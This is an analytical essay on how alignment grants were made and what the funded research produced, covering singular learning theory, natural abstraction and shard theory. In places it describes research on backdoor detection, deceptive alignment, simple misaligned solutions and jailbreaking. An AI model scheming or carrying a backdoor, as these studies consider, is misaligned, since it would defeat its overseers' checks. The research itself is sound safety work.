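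Another commenter offered a partial reason. If a network with four hidden neurons learns from data generated by a network with three, it has a spare neuron. It can therefore represent the answer in many ways, and its λ is lower than if the data required all four. Skalse thought this assumed much of what needed explaining, namely that small networks describe the world well.

Skalse was less worried than Murfet about the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent because he thought experiments had shown the two to be quite similar. Louis (2024) describes a way to test this by comparing how likely each method is to find a particular function. Even a close match would show only that the two methods end with similar functions, and DevInterp also requires the changes along the way to match.

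By the end, Skalse and Murfet agreed that SLT would probably be useful for understanding phase transitions, which was the main purpose of DevInterp. The criticism therefore weakened broad claims about generalisation more than it weakened the 2023 project. But Timaeus's 2024 proposal relied on some of those claims. Timaeus wrote that its questions about safety training "hinge on generalization" and that SLT was well placed to answer them because it was a theory of generalisation. It did not mention the part of the problem that Murfet had called unsolved. Even FAR AI says, on its page for the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, that SLT explains why neural networks generalise.

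### Is "they will pivot" a good reason?

Gleave expected Timaeus to change direction, which could justify funding the team despite his doubts about its theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SLT has a 10% chance of success and that success would be worth 10 units. If SLT fails but the team moves to other work, that work is worth 2 units. The grant is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 units, compared with 1 unit if the team never changes direction.

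A funder could instead support a reliable team already doing work worth 2 units. In this example, Timaeus is the better choice only if it has more than about a 56% chance of changing direction when SLT fails. Expecting it to recognise a dead end "eventually" is not enough, because a late change is worth less. If Timaeus is certain to change direction but takes so long that its later work is worth only 1 unit, the total is 1.9, slightly less than the reliable team's 2.

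Researchers also find it hard to drop a theory they have built an organisation around. By 2024, Timaeus's staff, reputation and collaboration with Murfet all depended heavily on SLT. Neither the 2023 proposal nor the 2024 one named a result that would make the team give up SLT. If a search for transitions failed, the team would probably try better measurements first.

There was some evidence that Timaeus and Murfet were willing to revise their views. Timaeus stopped insisting on sharp transitions when larger models didn't show them, and Murfet publicly accepted criticism of how people had presented the theory. Murfet had also initially thought SLT wasn't useful for alignment, and had been extremely pessimistic about estimating the LLC in large networks. But he changed his mind both times by becoming more optimistic about SLT, which is much easier for its proponents than abandoning it.

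Better evidence would be a major line of work the team had stopped because of a negative result, or a written prediction with a deadline and a plan for what to do if it failed. Staff with skills useful outside SLT would also make a change more realistic. Gleave may have seen some of this in his monthly meetings, but he gave no examples.

The small grant covered only part of what Timaeus had asked for, and the team's other research had opened new possibilities, so it started with the safety test, the last of its four projects. That test also relied on the LLC, so the decision shows that the team could change its priorities, but not that it would give up SLT.

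## How much do the write-ups reveal of what the grantmakers believed?

The write-ups reveal quite a lot about what individual grantmakers thought of the researchers, and sometimes what they thought of a research direction. They are weaker evidence of whether grantmakers thought a theory was likely to be true, because a grantmaker could usually decide on a grant without settling that question. Readers can also easily count one opinion several times, because a few people judged grants for both funders and some regrantors relied on each other.

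### One author per grant

In August 2019, according to the Long-Term Future Fund, the manager most excited about a grant normally wrote its summary. A reader who takes the summary for the whole fund's view will therefore tend to overestimate the fund's enthusiasm. If six managers' opinions of a grant follow a bell curve, the most favourable will typically be about 1.3 standard deviations above the average.

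But someone who argued for a grant did not always believe in the research, as Oliver Habryka's support for Alexander Turner shows.

By 2023 the manager who had evaluated an application usually wrote the write-up, and the fund often gave similar applications to the same manager, so one person's taste could shape most of what the public saw about a type of research. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager explained that if a colleague with a conflict of interest had affected a decision, the write-up described the conflict. Sometimes the fund also added an assessment by someone less involved. The published explanations of Turner's grants and John Wentworth's have only one author each, so readers can't tell how another manager would have explained them.

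The length of an entry and the size of a grant are both poor guides to how strongly the writer believed in the grant. Habryka blamed the short entries of November 2019 on internal restructuring, fundraising and discussions about the fund's scope. In July 2021, as Bergal and colleagues reported, the fund gave Aryeh Englander $100,000 to work half-time at a research laboratory while doing a PhD on AI safety. Evan Hubinger called this grant "quite marginal" and listed several ways it could turn out to be a bad idea. The grant he was most excited about was only somewhat larger, at $150,000, and went to Nick Hay, who wanted to test whether AI systems can learn to fit in with a group.

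Adam Gleave's entry on Joe Collman in the same report is unusually informative. Collman, who studied ways of using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, was receiving his third grant from the fund. Gleave thought Collman's latest idea was promising but could not fully assess it because no detailed account existed yet. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt and wrote that he would put more weight on concrete results if Collman applied again, which readers could later check. Nobody published a similar condition for Wentworth, whose later grants were several times larger than Collman's $35,000.

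### Opt-outs, rejections and missing scores

Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees opted out of public reports. They received $1.41 million, an average of about $27,000 each and roughly a tenth of the fund's spending in that period. The fund's list for the same months includes 69 grants, worth about $2.1 million, to recipients identified only as "Anonymous". These seem to be separate from the 52, because the fund said it had listed all its other grants. Some recipients in either group may have worked on natural abstraction, shard theory or developmental interpretability, so the list of grants to the three programmes could be incomplete.

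An opt-out is weak evidence that a grant was bad. In the discussion of the 2023 report, managers said that most people who asked for privacy did not want to be publicly associated with effective altruism. Only a minority worked on information that would be dangerous to publish. About 70% of the anonymous grants were for $30,000 or less.

The option to withdraw may have had a bigger effect on the published entries. Because grantees saw the drafts first, a manager who wanted an entry published had a reason to soften harsh criticism. Habryka's disagreement with Turner's research direction was published, so grantees evidently did not veto every serious doubt. But nobody outside the fund can tell what managers left out of other entries.

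The lack of information about rejections is a larger gap. In 2023–24 the fund turned down about three-quarters of the applications it considered seriously, and it published reasons for almost none of those decisions. An outsider would learn a lot from knowing how many other proposals on natural abstraction or shard theory the managers had seen, because the same list of grants could come from accepting half of such proposals or a tenth. Managers who accept half probably think better of the theory than managers who accept a tenth.

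One manager later explained in an online discussion why the fund had rejected a research camp it had supported before. The manager was unexcited about almost all of the research directions and team leaders, thought the leaders were much worse than in earlier years, and considered funding only the few good teams. Here the manager judged the research much more directly than the fund did in most of its reasons for approving grants.

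The fund also kept its numerical ratings private. The rough account of how six managers scored Wentworth's $35,000 proposal in 2021 is a rare exception. Published ratings for his later grants would have shown whether the managers' enthusiasm rose with the amounts.

Some of the reasoning missing from the public write-ups may never have been recorded. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) describes an assessment of the LTFF by Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors. The researchers recommended the fund and thought its basic process for choosing grants was good, but they wanted it to improve the quantity, diversity and quality of the reasoning it recorded. They attributed the shortcomings mainly to a rapid rise in applications. They spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning.

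Neither the LTFF nor Manifund was especially secretive compared with similar funders. According to *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, Manifund's regrantors wrote a few paragraphs per grant, and EA Funds wrote one sentence for the vast majority of its grants. Founders Pledge, another group of funds, also published one sentence for most grants.

### What a yes meant

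LTFF managers explicitly estimated the costs and benefits of perhaps 5–20% of grants. One manager had estimated these for whole classes of grant, such as independent research or websites, and then applied rough heuristics to each application.

Another manager usually compares a grant with several that only just deserved funding. If each of those cost $40,000, for example, nine of them would cost as much as two grants like Wentworth's, which was $180,000. The manager would then ask whether the two larger grants would do more good than the nine smaller ones. The manager can answer that without putting a probability on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

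Some invented values show how low that probability could be. Suppose the smaller grant is worth 1 unit, and Wentworth's work is worth 100 units if his theory is right and 3 if it is wrong. His grant has to be worth at least 4.5 units, which requires about a 1.5% chance that the theory is right. A manager who gave the theory a 2% chance and another who gave it 90% would both vote for the grant, and both might honestly call it exciting.

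Caleb Parikh, who led the fund in its last years, published one of the few numbers for how much a grantmaker's doubts mattered. The grant was $72,827 for a workshop in Japan organised by Conjecture, an AI safety company. Parikh doubted the judgement and integrity of Conjecture's chief executive, and suspected that the grant might free the company's own money for something less valuable. He therefore treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, though he warned that this discount was not particularly reliable. Habryka gave no comparable figure for his doubts about shard theory, so his "not that excited" could mean almost anything from a mild preference for other work to near-certainty that the theory was wrong.

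The managers also raised their bar for funding at the end of 2022, so approval before then is weaker evidence that they rated a grant highly. An estimated 28% of the grants made earlier that year would have failed the new bar, assuming the managers had rated grants consistently. The fund has not said which grants these were. Wentworth ($180,000), Logan Smith and David Udell each received a grant in 2022 before the change. If each of these three grants had a 28% chance of failing the new bar, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would have failed is about 63%.

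Turner's two 2023 grants and Liam Carroll's grant to explain singular learning theory (SLT) met a higher standard because they came after the change. But the fund raised the standard because money was scarcer, so the managers might have liked the research in a rejected 2023 proposal just as much as before. By July 2023, the fund was so short of money that it had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the standard.

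### Counting the same opinion twice

Several grants to one project are stronger evidence that it is good than a single grant only to the extent that the grantmakers judged it independently. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a project is good, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that each independent favourable opinion doubles the odds. Four such opinions raise the odds to 16 to 4, or 80%. If three of the four grantmakers simply followed the first, the odds double only once, to 2 to 4, or 33%.

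Real followers usually know something themselves. If each of the three knew enough to raise the odds by another 20%, the chance would be about 46%.

The four regrants to Jesse Hoogland's team in 2023 fall between the extremes, and exactly where depends on the question. Marcus Abramovitch said he could not judge SLT, and Ryan Kidd relied partly on Hubinger, so their grants add little to Hubinger's opinion of the theory. But Hubinger, Kidd and Abramovitch each had their own impressions of how good the researchers were. Three independent favourable opinions would take the same starting odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The grants are therefore considerably better evidence about Hoogland and his colleagues than about SLT.

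Manifund's records also leave out the regrantors who looked at a project and passed. If ten had passed, and each pass lowered the odds by a tenth, the chance after four independent endorsements would fall from 80% to about 58%. But an outsider can't know how much to subtract, since a regrantor may pass because their budget is spent or another regrantor has already paid.

Some of the same people also judged grants for both funders. Hubinger and Gleave had both been LTFF managers before they supported Hoogland's team through Manifund. Thomas Larsen evaluated applications for the LTFF in 2023 and was a Manifund regrantor by 2025. Hubinger supported both Wentworth and Hoogland, whose theories differ, so his support doesn't count twice for either theory. But if he tends to overrate ambitious mathematical approaches to alignment, he probably overrated both projects, and having two funders would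 not have corrected for that.

Regrantors have continued to back the same projects as one another and to rely on people they trust. In the grantmaking cycle that began in 2025, more than one regrantor funded seven of the eight projects that received the most money through Manifund. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and said that colleagues had heavily influenced his view. Larsen gave $40,000 for research on how AI systems might interact with agents they can't communicate with, after receiving uniformly positive references from several people he trusted.

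Relying on such advice is often sensible, and grantmakers who disclose it help readers avoid counting the same advice twice. Grants without comments are harder to interpret. In February 2026 five regrantors together gave $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of very advanced AI. Manifund shows comments from the three largest contributors but only amounts for the other two. Those two may have studied Forethought's work closely, or they may have just added to a grant that Neel Nanda, the largest contributor, had already decided to make.

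### Whose judgement donors were buying

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Parikh explained why the managers closed the LTFF and did not hand its name to a new team. He thought the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

He also thought that grantmakers rarely have "deep" models of an area without many years of prior experience in it. Without such a model, he argued, they struggle to become convinced of a very promising idea that others overlook or look down on. This was why the fund relied on part-time managers. The fund's record on the three programmes gives his view some support. Hubinger, a working alignment researcher, wrote the only LTFF explanation that discusses the natural abstraction hypothesis itself. Habryka was also a part-time grantmaker, but in 2019 he put little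 weight on his own view of Turner's research, which suggests that practical experience of one kind of work doesn't guarantee a deep model of another.

Parikh gave other reasons that had little to do with beliefs about research. Other funders had started making many small grants in the area, and the managers had competing opportunities. Unusual grants, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, could also create legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, and Parikh limited what he would consider because of those risks. The fund may therefore have passed over some grants out of legal caution, as when it referred Wentworth to a private donor in 2021.

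The managers planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had recently started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to defer to and by how much. If the platform published those choices alongside the rankings, outsiders could see whether funders had relied on many different evaluators or on the same few. Conflicts of interest would remain, though. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money, but one reader pointed out that in such a small field the managers would still often be judging friends and former colleagues.

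### The case for publishing reasons

Some donors wanted more than trust in particular managers. In the discussion under *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, a critic accepted that a fund might reasonably serve only donors who could assess its managers, but objected that EA Funds marketed itself as suitable for most people, even though most people can't make that assessment. Public reasons, even incomplete ones, give those donors something to assess.

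*Review of past grants* concerns a $100,000 grant for a video game, and someone in the discussion asked for analysis comparable to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. A defender of the LTFF replied that no such analysis exists for work on the long-term future, and that anyone who needed that level of rigour should not donate to the LTFF. This is partly fair, because nobody can measure how many lives a theorem about abstraction has saved. But a fund manager can still write down how likely a theory seems, what result would change that estimate, and whose opinion the manager is relying on, all without GiveWell's data.

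Written reasons also let grantmakers check their earlier judgment. When Linchuan Zhang reassessed the Manifold grant in 2023, he could compare the team's progress with his original notes. Without them, he might have misremembered the grant as a bet on prediction markets rather than on the founders. Written reasons also help donors, including some who disagree with the fund's priorities. One reader of the 2023 report, who mainly cared about global health, said the detailed entries made him more comfortable with how the money was spent. He still found it hard to compare $100,000 for six months of one person's research with treating more than 50,000 patients in rural Uganda.

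The main drawback of explaining grants in detail is the time it takes. As applications to the LTFF rose, time spent explaining old grants left less for new applicants. A fund could limit this time by choosing a few grants at random each quarter and explaining them properly. That would give readers a fairer picture than a larger number of write-ups that managers picked because they were interesting.

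### What the successor promised

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund as the LTFF's successor on 11 August 2026, the date of its EA Forum announcement, *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Its head, Lowe Lundin, works full-time and previously ran an AI grantmaking programme at another foundation, so the fund does not rely on part-time judges as the LTFF did. Parikh advises it. Giving What We Can declined to apply its favourable assessment of the LTFF to the new fund, which has a different team and scope (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). It plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine.

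Lundin promised regular public reports, quarterly at first, with breakdowns by cause area and grant size, an assessment of impact, and "representative write-ups" of what the fund paid for and why. These write-ups could correct one weakness of the LTFF's later reports, whose longer entries Zhang had described as atypical, but much depends on how the fund picks them. Private grants will stay out of the public database but count toward the totals. Lundin did not promise to publish ratings or reasons for rejections.

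The first quarterly report does not seem to have come out by early October 2026. It was not yet late, since Lundin had promised it before the end of the year. Lundin had also asked people to judge the fund by its reports once they appeared.

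## What did the funded research produce?

In a toy network, the developmental interpretability (DevInterp) team found a sharp transition where its theory predicted one, but in a small language model it found only gradual stages. The team later developed a measurement that runs on models with billions of parameters, and a way of choosing training data that changes which solution a small network learns. John Wentworth's programme produced theorems, and other people's experiments on real networks gave mixed support to his natural abstraction hypothesis. Alexander Turner's group produced a useful steering method, but its experiments barely tested how rewards shape values.

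### A transition in a toy network

One of the test cases in the 2023 DevInterp proposal was a small network that stores more features than it has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a version with six inputs and two hidden dimensions in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. In each example, one input has a value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. The network must compress the six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct them. It assigns each input an arrow in a plane, and in the important solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the six inputs, and a hexagon represents all six.

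The hexagon is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.048 compared with 0.069 for the pentagon. The network has 18 parameters, made up of 12 weights and 6 biases (constants added before the output). Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, so 17 directions affect it, and the learning coefficient is half that number, 8.5. In the pentagon, the two weights and one bias for the neglected input can also vary without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and a coefficient of 7.

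This is the trade-off in the free energy formula, and here researchers could calculate both sides of it exactly. The formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 training examples. Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling parameter settings from the Bayesian learner's distribution, with ten datasets at each size, and sorting the samples by polygon. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples. This is a good result for singular learning theory (SLT), because the formula is only guaranteed to hold with unlimited data and nobody knew whether a few hundred examples would be enough. Chen and colleagues thought any agreement below about 400 examples meant little.

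They then trained the network by gradient descent. They started one set of runs close to a four-sided arrangement, to make transitions easier to see, and 400 others from samples of the Bayesian learner's distribution at 100 examples. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose at each drop. The flat periods matched the polygons identified in the theory.

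But none of the ordinary training runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon, a switch whose timing the theory had predicted well for a Bayesian learner. Chen and colleagues suggested that gradient descent might rarely make this switch, or that the two arrangements might be too far apart. They therefore proposed a weaker connection, in which every transition in ordinary training has a Bayesian counterpart but not the other way round. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they saw, and was inconclusive for those two.

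The weaker connection is still useful for explaining a transition after seeing it, but much less useful for predicting which transitions a network will go through, or when.

### From jumps to stages

The other test case in the proposal was induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. For *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its LLC throughout training. They drew a boundary between two stages wherever the LLC briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure that matched those boundaries.

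| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token (a short piece of text) tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and starts to use the position of each token |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Parts of the first layer begin to look back at the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer |
| 5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

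They did the same with a model of about 50,000 parameters that had to work out a linear relationship from examples in its input. Its training also had five stages. The model first learned to ignore the examples and guess the average, then, between steps 1,000 and 40,000, learned to use them. In the next two stages it got worse on unusually large inputs but kept improving on typical ones. Again they found nothing significant in the fifth stage.

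These changes are far more gradual than the switch in the free energy formula, where 2% more data can reverse the preferred solution. The induction heads took 8,500 steps to form, as many as all the training before them. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes to be more gradual in larger models, separated by short periods in which the network settles near one solution. A plausible reason is that the LLC is a single number for the whole network. If hundreds of structures form at slightly different times, the total may rise smoothly even if each forms suddenly. Hoogland and colleagues expected only large changes, such as learning to use the context, to show up as separate stages.

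The new definition made the programme easier to apply and harder to refute, because many curves level off somewhere, whereas a sudden jump is a more demanding prediction. The evidence therefore has to come from how well the stage boundaries match other measurements. Four of the five stages in each model matched another measurement, and retraining with different random starting points gave similar boundaries. But the team chose most of its other measurements to suit each model and looked for matches, so some would probably have turned up anyway. The match with induction heads is the most convincing, because other researchers had already worked out how to detect them.

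The LLC also fell in some stages, including the third stage of the language model. In the standard account, a learner with more data moves to a more accurate and more complex solution, so the LLC should rise. The formula allows a fall if the loss stays the same, because an equally accurate but simpler solution has a lower free energy. But Hoogland and colleagues wrote that fully explaining these falls was an open problem. Although their title includes the word "drives", they had also not shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure, and they listed this as future work.

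The original central claim, that networks acquire important structure in phase transitions, had good support in a network with 18 parameters. A looser claim about stages had replaced it in language models. Timaeus described its results more strongly in its review of 2024, saying it had published a series of papers that "verify key predictions" of SLT.

The Manifund regrants were only partly responsible for either study. Timaeus counted both as successes of the project Manifund had supported, but neither paper acknowledges Manifund by name. Chen and colleagues acknowledge money from the Australian Research Council and Google for one co-author. Work on the second paper used Google's computers and had support from a fellowship, private sponsors and another grant programme.

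### What happened to the four projects of 2024

Jesse Hoogland closed the 2024 Manifund project in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped. Timaeus had raised about an eighth of what it wanted, and he wrote that the team had not tried to complete all four proposed projects because of the funding shortfall and the changes in priorities that come with doing research. He reported on every project, including those that produced no results, so his closing report is more useful than most of what grantees publish.

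For its safety test, the team wanted to use singular learning theory to tell a model that had memorised a benchmark from one that had learned to solve it. It called the work "singular psychometrics" and expected to finish by the end of March 2025. It never published the results, because other researchers had independently taken up some of the main ideas. These included item response theory, a statistical method for estimating the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people or models answering them. Some of the remaining work went into a paper on compression.

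Timaeus did not build the backdoor detector that donors paid for in 2024. Someone else proposed and completed a similar project using the Bayesian influence function, a related tool that estimates how individual training examples affect a model. Hoogland described the results as successful, and they are some evidence that the idea was sound.

The conceptual part of the research on simplicity and deceptive alignment became a position paper. The practical part led to a method called patterning, which the team was still developing in 2026.

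The team did not do the many-shot jailbreaking project, but it studied related questions in a 2026 paper on drawing out a model's abilities without the usual training method.

Adam Gleave had predicted that Timaeus would change direction if SLT turned out to be a dead end. The close-out shows that the team drops projects readily, but the compression and patterning papers are both based on SLT, so his prediction has not really been tested.

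### What the LLC measures in large models

In 2024 Daniel Murfet said he had basically no idea whether LLC estimates for language models were accurate. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) was partly an attempt to find out. It compared the LLC with how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded before its predictions suffer, which anyone can measure.

The two should be related. If the extra loss near a solution is w², a weight can be off by about √ε before the loss rises by ε. If it is w⁴, the weight can be off by ε^(1/4), which is a larger error when ε is small. Now suppose you want the extra loss to be 16 times smaller. In the first case you need to store the weight four times as precisely, which takes two more bits. In the second, twice the precision is enough, which takes one. The learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, so the solution with half the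 coefficient needs half as many extra bits. For a model with d weights, the general rule is approximately:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on saved copies of the Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to one of a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Models with a higher LLC needed more values. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

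This is the best evidence so far that LLC estimates are meaningful in models of this size. But the 0.98 figure is less impressive than it looks, because both quantities rose during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be closely correlated. The team also left some saved copies out of the fits. It still thought there was probably a gap between the estimated and true values, and said the estimates were sensitive to the settings used to compute them.

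The result doesn't resolve Joar Skalse's objection that a network with a low learning coefficient need not compute a simple function. Rounding tests how precisely a network's weights have to be stored, and a network could tolerate a lot of rounding while still computing something that most people would call complicated.

Timaeus claimed in 2024 that the LLC was ready for models with billions of parameters, and it was right about the engineering. In its review of that year, Timaeus said the scaling work had removed its main concerns about tractability. But it never published the application it had in mind, a safety test based on a model's internals.

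### The argument about simple, misaligned solutions

*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), starts from the fact that two networks can do equally well in training and still work differently inside. They may behave differently in situations the training data did not cover. The paper points out that most current alignment methods, such as training on human preferences, work by changing the data a model learns from. Developers who rely on these methods need to know what internal structure a given set of data will produce, but at present they mostly don't.

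They then use the free energy formula to describe a worse problem. Suppose the behaviour developers want fits the data best but is complex, while a misaligned solution fits slightly less well but is simple. A Bayesian learner will prefer the misaligned solution until it has enough data, even if the developers have perfectly specified what they want. With the invented numbers used earlier, a developer who stopped at 50,000 examples would get the misaligned one.

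The position paper gives a clear argument for why simplicity might matter for safety, but no experiment to test it. The argument assumes that gradient descent prefers roughly the solutions that a Bayesian learner would prefer at some amount of data, which the paper presents as a hypothesis. The toy network didn't make the expected move to the hexagon, which is a reason for caution about this assumption. Timaeus had also originally wanted to know why training against a backdoor made the backdoor more specific. The formula offers a possible explanation, but the paper doesn't test it on a backdoored model.

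Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues considered the objections that this kind of understanding is unnecessary for alignment and that it is out of reach. They replied that people have not managed earlier dangerous technologies safely with only a shallow, trial-and-error understanding, and that a hard project may still be necessary. The second reply is true but won't help a funder much, because a funder also needs to know how likely this research is to succeed when choosing between it and the alternatives.

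### Patterning

Patterning is the closest the programme has come to a new alignment technique. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose the internal structure they want a network to have and work out what training data would produce it, whereas interpretability researchers study the structure of a network that has already been trained.

The method relies on a quantity called a susceptibility, which measures how much some feature of the network would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Researchers estimate it for many examples and many features and collect the results in a matrix, χ. If dh is a small change in the weights given to the examples, the features change by approximately:

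dμ = χ dh

The researchers invert the equation to find the smallest reweighting of the data that should produce a particular change in the features, if any reweighting can.

The first experiment used a 3-million-parameter language model of the same design as in the 2024 study. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to induction heads, which were mostly in repeated phrases. They then trained four models at each of four weights, counting those tokens zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. At a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At higher weights, the heads formed sooner. Models trained normally usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three.

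Unsurprisingly, a model learns less about repeated phrases when they don't count in training. The researchers' method of picking out the tokens by measuring the network is more interesting. This method could be valuable for studying a structure whose cause is unknown, but people had understood the cause of this one for years.

The second experiment is a better test. Small networks learned to say whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. Following an earlier study, Wang and Murfet left out of the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "())(". A network could therefore get a perfect training score either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Testing it on the missing strings shows which rule it learned, since a network that counts will wrongly accept them.

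Both rules have the same loss, so their free energies differ only in the λ log n term. Each extra unit of λ makes a solution n times less likely for a Bayesian learner. The researchers looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. One kind was a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))". Both rules reject it, so it doesn't directly show which is right. But the measurements suggested that adding more of these strings would make the nesting solution more complex and push networks towards counting.

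They trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| More strings chosen to favour counting | 0.4% |
| More strings chosen to favour nesting | 49.7% |

With the strings that favour counting, all 100 networks learned to count. The researchers checked the LLC separately and found that, as they had intended, it had risen substantially for networks that check nesting and hardly at all for those that count.

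Pushing networks the other way worked less well. The extra strings were meant to make counting more complex, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggested that this might be because the equation holds only for very small changes in the data, and theirs were not small. The outcome was still in the intended direction, but anyone using the method for safety would need it to work as designed.

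A bigger obstacle to using it on deception seems to be the need for labelled examples. The team chose its strings by measuring 30 existing networks, some of which counted and some of which checked nesting. To steer a model away from deception in the same way, developers would seem to need examples of both the honest and the deceptive solution, and a way to tell them apart. But deception, the behaviour they most want to prevent, is also the one they are least likely to have a labelled example of.

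Hoogland wrote in the close-out that the applied work targets biases in reward models, the models that score a system's answers during training, but the main experiments in the January 2026 version of the paper are on induction heads and brackets. Patterning is still a better reply to Gleave's doubts about SLT's explanatory power than anything the team had in 2024, because the researchers used the theory to decide what to change, and for the counting rule they got both the outcome and the mechanism they expected.

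### The two-year forecast

In July 2023 the team expected its work to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years. By July 2025 it had a position paper and a measurement that worked on much larger models than before. Neither is really an alignment technique, because they don't change what a model does. Patterning does change a model's behavior, but it appeared in January 2026, two and a half years after the proposal, and only in small networks. The forecast was too optimistic, though not wildly so if a prototype counts as a technique.

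Timaeus set itself a harder target at the start of 2025, when it said it would focus on techniques that could "meaningfully impact the safety of current and near-future frontier models". The compression and patterning papers do not show such an impact.

The self-assessments have also become less confident. In 2024 the team was confident that DevInterp was viable. The team has since merged into a larger organisation, Resolution, which describes its research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail". That description covers more than SLT, but it is a more accurate way to talk about research at this stage.

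### Natural abstraction

The main mathematical result on natural abstraction is in Wentworth and David Lorell's paper on latent variables that are stable across ontologies. It concerns two learners who make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden quantities. If one learner's quantity meets the two conditions for a natural latent, the paper proves that the other learner's concepts can be translated into it. It also proves that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee this. The results hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately true, as is nearly always the case in practice, including for the coin of unknown bias.

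This is progress on the theory since the 2019 and 2021 grants, but it still doesn't show that a trained network's concepts are natural latents.

Experiments on real networks bear on the broader claim that different systems converge on the same concepts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues link Wentworth's view to the idea that the algorithms a network learns reflect the world and not just the particular model. They cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues in support, and a 2023 paper by Chughtai and colleagues as a reason for doubt. Huh and colleagues argue that as models get better, they represent the same data in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on problems from abstract algebra. The networks all drew on the same family of solutions, but which members a given network used was largely arbitrary.

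The bracket experiment adds to the doubts about the hypothesis, because networks trained on the same original data split into two groups, one that counted brackets and one that checked nesting. The researchers had removed exactly the strings that distinguish the two rules. A supporter of the hypothesis could fairly reply that real data rarely has such a gap, and that a learner with richer data might have only one good option. But alignment often involves the same difficulty, since "do what people want" and "do what people will approve of" agree on most of the data a developer can collect. Two networks could learn different concepts there as well.

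There is also modest evidence for Wentworth's view. Wang and Murfet mention a 2026 study that grouped text by how it affected a language model with 14 million parameters. Half of the groups matched features that a completely different method had found in a model with 70 million. Wentworth would expect some overlap between different methods and models, but the other half of the groups did not match, and both models came from the same family.

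The evidence for convergence is mixed. It supports the general hypothesis more than Wentworth's particular mathematics, because none of these studies checked whether anything inside a network meets the conditions for a natural latent. Most of the researchers who produced this evidence were not the ones the Long-Term Future Fund had paid to develop the theory.

### Shard theory

Turner's group did its best-known experiments on a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the group put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout of the maze. The group found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location. They could partly redirect the network to a place they chose by changing the activity in those channels.

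Lawrence Chan divided shard theory into nine claims. These results bear mainly on the first, that agents consist of shards, and the third, that active shards compete to influence decisions. The network behaved as if it had more than one goal, and the context determined which one it pursued. That is roughly what one would expect from shard theory, and it counts against the view that training always produces a single clean goal. But the results come from one small network, and Chan's complaint still applies, because nobody had a definition of a shard that would settle whether those eleven channels were one shard, part of one or several.

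The experiments barely test the claims that matter most for safety. The sixth claim is that an agent's values depend heavily on its early experience, and the seventh is that trainers can reliably produce the values they want by choosing when to give rewards. Testing either would require training many agents with different reward schedules and comparing the results, but Turner's group started with a network that was already trained. The maze experiments also provide little evidence about whether more sophisticated agents come to pursue reward itself, since a network whose only input is a picture of a maze has no obvious way to represent the process that rewards it.

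The language model experiments are even further from the theory, because the model they used, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), learned by predicting text, not by receiving rewards for its actions. In one example, the group took the difference between the model's activations for "Love" and "Hate", multiplied it by five, and added it to the model's activations while it continued a sentence beginning "I hate you because". The continuation became affectionate.

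Steering worked well as a tool, and Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple soon wanted to build on it. On this evidence, Habryka was right to be more enthusiastic about steering than about shard theory.

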